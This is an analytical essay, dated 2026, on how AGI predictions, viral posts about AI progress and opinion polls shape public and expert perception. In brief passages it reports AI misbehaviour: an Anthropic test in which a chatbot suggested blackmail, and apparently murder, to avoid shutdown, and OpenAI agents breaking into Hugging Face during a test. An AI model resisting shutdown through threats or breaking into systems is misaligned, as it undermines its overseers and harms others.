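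The AI industry spends a lot fighting the people who warn about AI, which would be odd if their warnings were good advertising. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed "doomers" for an attack on Altman's home, and the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blamed them for consumers' dislike of AI. That dislike is evident in a Pew survey cited by Fortune (2026), in which 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and only 10% were more excited than concerned.

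Warnings about AGI could still be advertising if they are aimed at investors, who might pay more for a frightening technology even if the public hates it. They may also help one company at the expense of others, as the super PACs allege when they accuse safety advocates of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Both explanations are plausible, but each applies only to particular speakers and audiences. Critics object that claims about AGI can't be disproved. Their own theory has the same problem if they count optimism, fear and silence about AGI all as marketing, because then no statement by a company could count against it.

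A speaker's interest also doesn't make a claim false. It affects how much listeners can learn from hearing it. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years. A company leader would predict it with a probability of 90% if it really were coming and 80% if it were not, since the prediction helps the company either way. Hearing the prediction should then raise the listener's estimate only slightly:

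0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 22%

Suppose a particular employee would resign in alarm with a probability of 4% if AGI were coming and 1% if it were not. That resignation should raise a listener's estimate that AGI is coming from 20% to 50%, but only if the listener had picked out the employee in advance. In a company of 2,000 such employees, about 20 would resign even if AGI were not coming, and any one of those resignations could go viral. The useful figure would be the total number of resignations, which a viral post about one of them doesn't show.

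### Four predictions and what happened

Legg's forecast has a date and a probability, so people will be able to check it after 2028. Many other forecasts are too flexible to check. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. Marcus's remark that AGI was "not that close" had no date.

The table compares two predictions by enthusiasts with two by sceptics. Yann LeCun, one of the sceptics, was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time.

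| Speaker | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, in an interview on X, April 2024 | AI will be smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025 and within two years at most | Too early |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents will soon join the workforce | Right for programming, slower in most other jobs |
| Yann LeCun, on Lex Fridman's podcast, January 2022 | A model trained only on text will never learn that pushing a table also moves the things on it | Wrong by 2023 |
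| Gary Marcus, in a $100,000 bet offered to Musk, 2022 | AI will not pass three of five tests by 2029 | Undecided, but looking doubtful |

Musk's two-year deadline for AI smarter than every human passed in April 2026. METR's three-hour result for Mythos on software tasks, published the following month, was impressive but fell short of what such an AI would achieve. Altman's prediction was more accurate partly because it was easier to fulfill, since an agent can join the workforce without being able to do anyone's whole job.

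LeCun's example soon failed, as chatbots began answering such questions correctly. He could reply that they had learned to talk about tables without understanding them, but his original prediction was that text would not teach them even that. Marcus's tests involve understanding films and novels, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing long programs without bugs, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI can already do much of the last task and answer detailed questions about whole novels. But most of the tests include a word such as "reliably" or "arbitrary", so Marcus and his opponents could argue about the result for years.

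Four predictions are far too few to show which side forecasts better, and either side could choose four that suited it. But they do show why a sceptic's record on AGI can look better than their record on AI in general. Anyone who said in 2022 that AGI would not arrive by 2025 was right, even if they greatly underestimated how capable AI would be by now.

### Do audiences reward accuracy?

No study has checked whether commentators who are right about AI gain more followers than those who are wrong. The closest evidence comes from politics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored thousands of forecasts by 284 experts and found that the experts most in demand with the media were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. He suggested that audiences like confident stories, which experts who see several sides of a question rarely tell.

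The delay before a prediction can be checked also weakens the incentive to be accurate about AGI. A commentator gets likes, subscribers and fees within days of making a prediction, but it may take five years to fail, and by then most of the audience will have forgotten it. Musk still has the most followed account on X, although people follow him for many reasons besides his forecasts.

Spartz's most popular video became a hit after Spartz changed one word in its title. The video, which flopped at first, covered an experiment in which Anthropic's chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz replaced "blackmail" with "murder", which was based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper but was more alarming than the main finding. 虎嗅网 complains that headlines and short videos about the blackmail result also left out its conditions. The researchers had deliberately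 removed every acceptable alternative, and the model did not blackmail anyone under normal conditions.

Accurate posts can reach millions of people too. Avisha NessAiver, a science communicator at the Berkeley camp, made a TikTok debunking false claims about how much water data centres use. It had more than 6 million views and 800,000 likes. An influential long essay on the same subject by Andy Masley had 452 likes, though it was on a different platform, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

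## What happened when posts about AI progress went viral?

Between October 2025 and September 2026, four claims about AI on social media each set off a large public argument. The claims were that GPT-5 had solved open problems in mathematics, that AI was about to upend most office work, that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, and that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives. Only the first was simple enough for one expert to refute.

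### The Erdős problems, October 2025

Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science work, posted on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who posed more than a thousand problems, many still open. If Weil had been right, this would have been some of the best evidence at the time that a chatbot could do original mathematics.

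Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website cataloguing the problems, called the post a dramatic misrepresentation. Bloom lists a problem as open when he doesn't personally know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers he had missed, in which other mathematicians had already solved the ten problems. Weil was passing on a post by an OpenAI researcher, who had more carefully described the problems as "listed as open". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted his post.

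Bloom corrected the claim quickly because he knew what his own list meant, and he was right about what GPT-5 had done. But anyone who concluded that AI couldn't do new mathematics was soon wrong. In January 2026 Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, credited AI with solving an open Erdős problem more or less autonomously. In October OpenAI's models proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about the limits of computation, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*. In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is far more famous than anything on Weil's list.

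People who believed Weil's false post may have ended up with a better idea of where AI mathematics was heading than people who enjoyed the correction. A researcher who counts false claims in a feed therefore can't assume that each one makes its readers' expectations less accurate.

### "Something Big Is Happening", February 2026

Matt Shumer, who runs a small AI company, published an essay that got tens of millions of views on X. He compared the moment to February 2020, when a few people were worrying about a new virus and most were carrying on as usual. He wrote that AI could now do the technical work of his job, and that people in law, finance, medicine and other office professions should expect the same within one to five years, or sooner.

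Gary Marcus objected that Shumer had offered no data for his claim that AI could build complicated apps without errors. Shumer did cite METR's finding that the best model tested at the time could complete software tasks that take a human expert nearly five hours, but Marcus pointed out that this figure was based on a success rate of only 50%. At an 80% success rate, METR's original figure for the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 27 minutes. Marcus also noted that in 2024 Shumer had announced a model whose test scores outsiders could not reproduce.

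Chilson and Frazier (2026) made a different criticism in *Something big is happening in AI*. They accepted that AI could do long, complex tasks at record speed, calling this the one thing Shumer got right, but they disliked the mood of his post. They argued that comparing AI to a pandemic that killed millions was bound to frighten people, and that frightened voters push legislators to restrict the technology. They also saw a contradiction in complaining that a few companies control AI while boasting that anyone can now build an app by describing it. That isn't much of a contradiction, since a company can control a product that millions of people use. Both writers have positions at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology, and their list of better topics included laws against restricting people's use of AI. They note that Shumer later said he hadn't meant to scare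 anyone.

Marcus thought Shumer had exaggerated what AI could do, while Chilson and Frazier thought he had drawn the wrong lesson from its abilities. A reader who saw only that "experts criticised the essay" wouldn't know that they had different objections.

By December 2026, Shumer looks largely right about programming. METR's figure at the stricter 80% rate had reached three hours by May, and Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. His wider forecast about office work still has years to run. A November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that US white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, mainly because employers hired fewer people. The report named AI as a possible cause.

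So far, the comparison with Covid has been the least accurate part of Shumer's essay. Many countries were in lockdown within six weeks of February 2020, but ten months after the essay appeared, most people with office jobs still have them.

### Was GPT-6 Astra AGI?

In September 2026 several people declared that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI. The best known was Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the company that makes most of the chips used to train AI. Nvidia's sales depend on customers believing that more computing power will bring more capable AI, so the declaration suited his business.

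Huang has tended to use an undemanding definition of AGI. Reuters reported in March 2024 that he expected AI to pass any human test within five years, and that he thought AGI could arrive that soon if people defined it as passing tests. By that standard, it is reasonable to describe a leading model of September 2026 as AGI.

GPT-6 Astra is not AGI by a standard based on work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. GPT-6 Astra met that standard on about 21% of projects, according to figures Anthropic published in November. The best agent a year earlier scored 2.5%, so this is a big improvement, but GPT-6 Astra still failed about four projects in five. It is even further from meeting the Forecasting Research Institute's much stricter definition of AGI. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and its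 own newer model scored higher in the same comparison.

People who replied that Astra was not AGI therefore had good evidence, but no reply could end the argument as Bloom's did. Weil had made a claim about ten particular problems, whereas Huang and his critics could agree about every test result and still disagree about what counts as AGI. A Community Note wouldn't help much either, because there is no false fact to correct. Someone who had never heard of the Remote Labor Index would learn from the exchange only that important people disagree about whether AGI is here.

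### Coxon's resignation thread

On 8 September 2026, a 27-year-old researcher called Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that executives expressed fear in private while sounding sensible in the press, and that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

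Coxon's first post passed 100 million views within days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). By 13 September, it had 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, according to the blogger paddo (2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Jan Leike made a similar complaint when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, and his post had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which got about 1 million views in 48 hours.

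Lichtenberg at one point mistakenly describes the views as "over 100 million accounts". Only 18% of US adults, or fewer than 50 million people, ever use X, so many of the views must have come from abroad or from people who saw the post more than once. Nobody knows how many viewers read all seven posts.

Much of the dispute was about Coxon himself. He had written of three years at the two companies, but he only joined Anthropic in July, so he had been there about two months. paddo says four months, which doesn't fit a July start. Coxon had also worked on building models, not on making them safe. But he left before his first Anthropic shares vested, so he seems to have given up money by leaving. A quotation attributed to Jensen Huang, calling the thread "outlandish", also circulated, but paddo could find no original source for it.

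The claim about what people inside the companies believe has held up well. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. On 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. These statements confirm that they hold the belief, but not that it is true. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate that nobody can check as of December 2026.

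Amodei also disagreed with Coxon about the remedy. In an essay published the day before the interview, he called for AI companies to pace their progress but wrote that this did not mean they should stop training new models. Congress has not passed the kind of ban Coxon raised.

### Why did this thread spread so far?

Coxon was less senior than Leike and said much the same thing, but his post had about 28 times as many views. Several explanations are possible, and most of them could be true at once.

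**Colleagues backed him up.** paddo thinks this is the main reason. Besides Hubinger, the Anthropic researchers Samuel Marks and Joe Benton supported Coxon's account, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution". The company had mostly stayed silent after earlier resignations. Support from named insiders makes a warning more believable, and each public reply or quote shows the original post to more people.

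This explanation may have the order of events backwards. Colleagues may have spoken up because the thread had already spread widely and reporters were asking about it. Insider support doesn't guarantee attention either. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and Pachocki, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, but it drew less attention than one departing researcher did. The comparison is loose, though, because the letter was milder than Coxon's thread and had no single person at its centre.

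**The audience was already hostile to data centres.** Lichtenberg gives this explanation the most space. Several pollsters found that American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64% told Reuters/Ipsos that building them quickly was not a good thing, and at least 71% opposed one in their own area in polls by Gallup and by the Economist and YouGov. Leike posted long before this shift and Sharma posted as it was starting, so the timing fits the explanation.

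Opposition to data centres doesn't explain the size of the response so well. It grew by perhaps a quarter between Sharma's post and Coxon's, while the number of views grew more than a hundredfold. People may also oppose a data centre because of their electricity bill and have no interest in superintelligence. Hostility could have made a huge response possible without explaining why Coxon's post got one.

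The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three AI policy accounts quoted the thread within 15 minutes of its posting. paddo interprets this as an ordinary press embargo, in which journalists get a story early and agree to hold it until a set time. Early engagement helps a post spread on X, so the preparation probably helped the thread spread at first. But when Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, announced his departure from Google through the New York Times in 2023, nothing similar happened on X. Later coverage of Coxon's thread came partly because its view count had become news.

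**Chance and changes to the algorithm.** View counts on X vary so much that a 28-fold gap between two similar posts is not surprising. Research on cascades suggests that small early differences can decide which post takes off. X also changed its ranking several times between the resignations, so a view count from 2024 and one from September 2026 come from quite different systems. In July 2026, for example, X began favouring posts from people who follow each other, which might help a post that many AI researchers were discussing among themselves.

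**AI agents had just misbehaved.** In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The incident, which Amodei's essay cited, would have made Coxon's warning sound less hypothetical than Leike's had two years earlier. This explanation seems at least as plausible as the one about data centres, because the incident bears directly on whether companies can control their systems.

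Sharma's post had about 5,000 reposts for 1 million views, or 5 per 1,000, while Coxon's had 164,000 for 169 million, or about 1 per 1,000. Coxon's post reached far more people even though a smaller share of its views led to reposts. The comparison is rough, because the rate would naturally fall as a post spread beyond people who care about AI safety, but it suggests that X's feed, large accounts and news coverage accounted for much of Coxon's larger audience.

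X could test these explanations better with an hourly record of views. If the post already had 50 million views when Hubinger replied, his endorsement can't have started the surge. If views jumped right after his reply, paddo's explanation would look much stronger. Without that record, the most reasonable guess is that the post spread because its launch was well prepared and its audience was unusually receptive, that colleagues' support sustained the attention, and that luck strongly affected the final view count.

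### Polls before and after the thread

There are several polls from before and after 8 September. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a Fox News poll from January. YouGov (2026) ran a poll for the Economist in May, and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. After the thread, Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes AP-NORC's poll of 2,140 adults, and Ortutay and Sanders of the Associated Press give the full set of answers. The table follows each source's wording as closely as possible.

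| Dates in 2026 | Poll | Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Fox News, in RealClearPolling | AI is moving too quickly / at the right pace / too slowly | 59% / 33% / 6% |
| 9–11 May | Economist and YouGov | The pace of AI development is too fast / about right / too slow | 71% / 27% / 2% |
| 29 May–3 June | The Argument, in Jain | It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
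| 13–15 September | Politico, in The Express Tribune | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity is almost certain / significant / moderate | 17% / 20% / 26% |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | AI is developing too fast / about right / too slow | 64% / 27% / 8% |
| Released 30 September | Quinnipiac University | Very / somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% / 35% |

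Comparing these polls directly can mislead because their questions and samples differed. The share who think AI is moving too fast goes from 59% to 71%, then down to 64% after the thread, which could wrongly suggest that Coxon calmed people down. On extinction, the 27% in June thought it was likely, while the 73% in September only had to be somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten survival, a much weaker view. The pollsters also recruited people differently, and The Argument counted only registered voters.

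Answers about extinction are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. In an early YouGov poll, 44% called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but the poll listed nine threats, and 25% gave the same answer about an alien invasion. In 2026, 41% told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but that question wasn't specifically about AI, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

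The answers a poll offers also affect its results on policy questions. Politico's respondents chose between pausing AI development (48%) and continuing it (31%). Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Many people who would choose a pause over continuing would prefer something in between, which probably explains the difference better than a collapse in support for stopping within two weeks.

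People can also rate AI as a large risk without feeling strongly about it. Landymore (2026) based the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* on the Politico poll, which measured how large people thought the risk was, not how frightened they felt. In June, only 6% of voters polled by The Argument named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high.

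### The questions that stayed the same

Three pollsters have repeated a question in the same form, which makes a fairer comparison possible.

Quinnipiac University's polls come closest to a before-and-after test. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% thought the opposite, little changed from the poll released on 30 March. The Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's thread and Amodei's essay all came between the two polls. But the question is about daily life, and a person can find AI useful at work while fearing what it might do in 2035. Quinnipiac published no March figure to compare with its 73% on human survival.

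Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest series. It asks people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
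| 2026 (22–28 June) | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The large jump came between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread. The figures have hardly moved since. Pew's latest survey, in June, came more than two months before Coxon's thread, so it can't measure the thread's effect, but it came after Shumer's essay. If the essay's tens of millions of views made Americans more worried about AI, the effect was too small or too brief for the survey to detect.

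YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a bigger change. YouGov asks how concerned people are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The question is ambiguous, because "concerned" could mean thinking extinction is likely or merely thinking it would be terrible. But if people read it the same way both times, liberals have become more worried.

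The three-year gap is far too long to credit the change to one week in September. The pattern doesn't suggest Coxon's influence either, because politicians of both parties took up his warning, including the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who called the risk "scary as hell". A more likely reason is that liberals came to associate AI with Donald Trump and the technology executives around him, though YouGov's figures can't be used to test that.

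CBS News polled Americans about AI in May and September, but on different subjects. The May poll was about jobs, and a majority expected AI to reduce the number available (CBS News, 2026). In September, most people worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI development without stopping it (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

### Can the thread take credit for any change?

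The best hint that opinion moved in September is YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18–21 September. In Britain, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after what it called "a series of warnings" that week.

But worry about AI was growing before Coxon posted. In August, McClain and Park (2026) reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that young adults' concern had continued to climb. A Bentley University and Gallup poll covered by Semafor had already found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good had risen from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. If concern rose again in September, some of that rise might have happened anyway.

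Too much else happened in the same few days to separate the effects of each event. Amodei's essay came out on 12 September, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman backed his call to slow down. Politico's poll began on 13 September, so respondents could have heard about Coxon, Amodei, the Hugging Face agents or all three. About half thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction really believe their warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Those answers might have been different in August, but nobody asked the same question then.

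The effect would be hard to detect in national polls, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that half of the 18% of Americans who use X saw the thread, and that it made one in five of them newly worried about extinction. The national figure would rise by 0.18 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.8 percentage points. Two polls with margins of error of about 3 points each can reliably detect only changes larger than about 4 points, so pollsters would need much bigger samples. News reports will have carried the message beyond X, which could make the true effect larger, but newspapers and television would then be partly responsible for it.

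The polls therefore give no good reason to attribute any change in opinion to the thread, but they can't rule out a small effect. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five differently worded surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them.

None of the poll questions above asked when AGI will arrive, so the polls would not have detected a change in people's timelines. Coxon's thread could have brought millions of people's timelines forward by several years, because he described companies as racing straight towards superintelligence.

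## Can a feed make experts seem to agree more, or less, than they do?

Someone who saw several Anthropic researchers backing Coxon's thread could easily have concluded that AI researchers in general agreed with him. Most people learn what experts think this way, from the few whose posts appear in their feeds. To judge how misleading this is, we need to know what the other experts think, and surveys are the best evidence available.

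### What researchers say when asked

In the newest survey, more than half of the participating AI researchers favour slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). In another survey, in October 2023, only 35% of researchers said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% preferred faster progress. Opinion may well have shifted, but the two surveys' questions differ too much to measure the change.

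*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the source of the 2023 figures and of the much-quoted dates of 2047 for AI that can do every task and 2116 for AI that can do every job. The team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Together, the respondents gave AI a 10% chance of beating humans at every task by 2027.

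The 2047 date depends on how the team asked the question. Some respondents named the year by which they would give human-level AI a 50% chance, and their answers put it 17 years away, in about 2040. Others from the same population of researchers gave the chance of human-level AI within 10, 20 and 50 years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away, in about 2057.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 date for AGI also leaves out a lot of uncertainty. Assuming AGI arrives this century, its experts gave a 25% chance of it arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it arrives this century at all, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. A post saying "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be wrong, since on these figures they think it slightly more likely that AGI won't have arrived by then.

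The institute itself has had to correct how it described a figure of this kind. Its report on an earlier survey gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the experts had predicted what share of the panel would say that rapid progress best described the state of AI, not the probability that it would happen. The institute changed the wording after critics pointed this out in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel.

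Most researchers don't respond to these surveys. Grace's had a response rate of 15%. A larger survey from University College London, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), collected more than 4,000 responses. Its response rate was only 4%, according to the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, which isn't a neutral source because it ran the Grace survey.

A low response rate matters if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts answers this fairly well: the invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar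 catastrophe, the same as everyone else. This makes it unlikely that an excess of alarmed researchers produced the result, though it can't show what the 85% who didn't reply would have said.

### Two surveys that seem to contradict each other

When the London team asked researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?", only about 3% mentioned existential risk. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes that researchers mostly aren't concerned about it. But in Grace's survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

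Both results can be true. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance and thinks AI is already filling the internet with lies may well name misinformation as their greatest worry. In the London survey, even the most common answer, malicious use, came from only 11% of respondents, and more people mentioned hype (5.1%) than existential risk (3.4%). Another 4% mentioned alignment and control, which often means much the same fear. The 3.4% figure is good evidence that extinction isn't the first worry most researchers think of, but weak evidence that they dismiss it.

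Experts' answers also vary widely when they choose from a list. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three risks out of 24 that concerned them most. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by 26.8% of the experts, compared with the 12.5% expected for each risk if they had picked at random.

Someone posting about AI can accurately say either "only 3% of AI researchers worry most about extinction" or "at least 38% give it a 10% chance". A reader whose feed contains only one of these claims will think researchers agree far more than they do.

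### Who counts as an expert?

Someone can make expert opinion sound much more alarming or reassuring by choosing which experts to cite. Grace and colleagues counted as an expert anyone who had recently published at a leading AI venue. But only about 10% of their respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and Grace and colleagues warn that skill in AI research isn't skill in forecasting. They cite a 2022 study in which AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%.

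People who have studied AI risk are not a neutral group to ask either. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, about 10% of those contacted. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, while others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. Respondents who knew less about safety research were less worried, and Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not having read that research.

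That may be right, but worried people are also more likely to read about safety, so the correlation would appear even if the reading changed nobody's mind. Field's abstract also overstates researchers' ignorance. It reports that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. In the detailed results, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and 37% knew at least a little about it. Posting the abstract's figure will make AI researchers look less informed than they said they were.

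Field also tested whether a short reading could change experts' minds. Each participant read one of four texts, including a summary of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI. Concern rose slightly, but the change wasn't statistically significant, and the texts had similar effects. Field concludes that experts hold firm worldviews. However, only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. By the rule of thumb used earlier for feed experiments, groups of that size can reliably reveal only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, which is very large for a five-minute reading. Asking people before and after the reading helps somewhat, but the study could still have missed a moderate effect.

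Social media can also affect who is included in a sample. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses forecasts from 421 people, whom the organisers recruited mainly through X and a newsletter. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and they had very short timelines. Describing this group as "people who work in AI" would present the views of a selection from an AI audience on X as the opinion of a profession.

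### How 10% of experts can fill 77% of a feed

Suppose 100 of 1,000 experts expect AGI within three years and the other 900 expect it later. Each of the 900 posts once a week, and the platform shows each post 1,000 times. Each of the 100 posts ten times a week, and the platform shows each post 3,000 times. Each week, the platform then shows the larger group's posts 900 × 1 × 1,000 = 900,000 times and the smaller group's posts 100 × 10 × 3,000 = 3 million times. The 10% of experts who expect AGI within three years therefore account for 77% of the expert posts users see.

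In general, if a share *p* of experts holds a view, posts *r* times as often as the others, and gets *a* times as many displays per post, then

visible share = *pra* ÷ (*pra* + 1 − *p*)

| Share of experts (*p*) | Posting rate (*r*) | Displays per post (*a*) | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 10% | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 53% |
| 10% | 10 | 3 | 77% |
| 40% | 4 | 1.5 | 80% |

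In this example, posting frequency has a larger effect than the algorithm. If a tenth of experts post ten times as often as the rest, they look like a slight majority even in a chronological feed. A tenfold difference is plausible because a few accounts write a large share of all posts about AI, but nobody has measured *r* or *a* for AI experts with short and long timelines. The formula also counts every time a post is displayed, while a reader who notices that ten posts came from the same person can treat them as one opinion.

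The formula works for any view, so a feed can exaggerate scepticism just as easily. The table's last row is a hypothetical case in which 40% of experts think current methods will never produce AGI. If they post four times as often as their colleagues and each of their posts is shown one and a half times as often, they will supply 80% of the expert posts users see. A journalist who judged the field by that feed would wrongly report that most experts had given up on current methods.

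Readers can't correct for this by studying the feed more closely. The visible share would be 77% if 10% of experts held the view and *r* × *a* were 30, but also if 62.5% held it and *r* × *a* were 2.

A feed can also make experts seem to disagree more than they do. Suppose 10% of experts are sure that AGI is imminent, 10% are sure it is a fantasy, and 80% are somewhere in between. If each expert at the extremes gets ten times as much exposure as each of the others, the extremes will take up about 71% of the feed (0.2 × 10 ÷ (0.2 × 10 + 0.8)). Readers will mostly see two opposing groups and hardly notice the majority in between.

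The best-known estimates of extinction risk give a similar impression. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, Elon Musk at up to 20% and Dario Amodei at 25%. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with Yann LeCun, at effectively zero. These figures refer to different outcomes and periods, so they aren't strictly comparable with each other or with a survey. Still, a reader who knew all five would have little reason to guess that the median in Grace's survey was 5%.

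### An illusion that needs no algorithm

Whom people follow can distort their impression of expert opinion, even if everyone posts equally often and the feed is chronological. Suppose only two of ten researchers, Ana and Ben, expect AGI very soon, and each of the other eight follows Ana, Ben and one more of the eight. All eight then see feeds in which two of the three people expect AGI very soon, although only two of the ten researchers do.

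A view that few people hold can look common if those people are popular, because popular accounts appear in more feeds. Kristina Lerman, Xiaoran Yan and Xin-Zeng Wu named this the majority illusion in 2016. It can be strong in AI, where the heads of companies have vast audiences and a typical conference author has almost none. But some of the most popular accounts belong to sceptics, and people who mainly follow those accounts will get the opposite impression.

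The remedy is to count each expert once, whether or not they have followers, and that is what a survey tries to do.

### Many posts, one source

Readers may also mistake repetition for agreement. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and then sees five experts predict that it will. Assume that each expert is twice as likely to make this prediction if it is true than if it is false. If all five reached their conclusions independently, the odds rise from 1:4 to 32:4, or 89%. If four of them were only repeating the fifth, the odds rise to 2:4, or 33%, even though the five posts could look identical in both cases.

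People are bad at telling whether several reports come from independent sources or repeat a single one. In a 2019 paper on the "illusion of consensus", the psychologists Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil gave participants several news articles that supported a claim. Participants found the claim about as convincing when all the articles relied on one original source as when each had its own. A feed makes this mistake easier to make, because posts often leave out where their authors got the idea.

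Old evidence can also seem new when it is republished. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) appeared in October 2026, but Daniel Kokotajlo had made the forecast change in its headline in January. The article supports the change with a survey from March 2025 and a remark that the AI researcher François Chollet made in 2024. Someone who had already heard all three would have learned nothing from the article about AI in October 2026, but might have come away feeling that experts were losing confidence.

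The 2025 survey is also easy to misread. It found that 76% of 475 researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, but this doesn't show when they expected AGI to arrive. A researcher could doubt that larger versions of today's models will be enough and still expect someone to find the missing idea by 2030.

### Why people join in

Copying others can be sensible for each person and still mislead the group. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how in 1992. Suppose AGI is far off, and each researcher has private evidence that points the right way two times out of three. The researchers announce their views one after another, and each hears all the earlier ones. If the first two say "soon", the third should say "soon" too, even if the third researcher's own evidence points to "late", because two pieces of evidence outweigh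 one. Everyone after that is in the same position. Once this information cascade starts, new announcements add no information, because people would say the same thing whatever their own evidence was.

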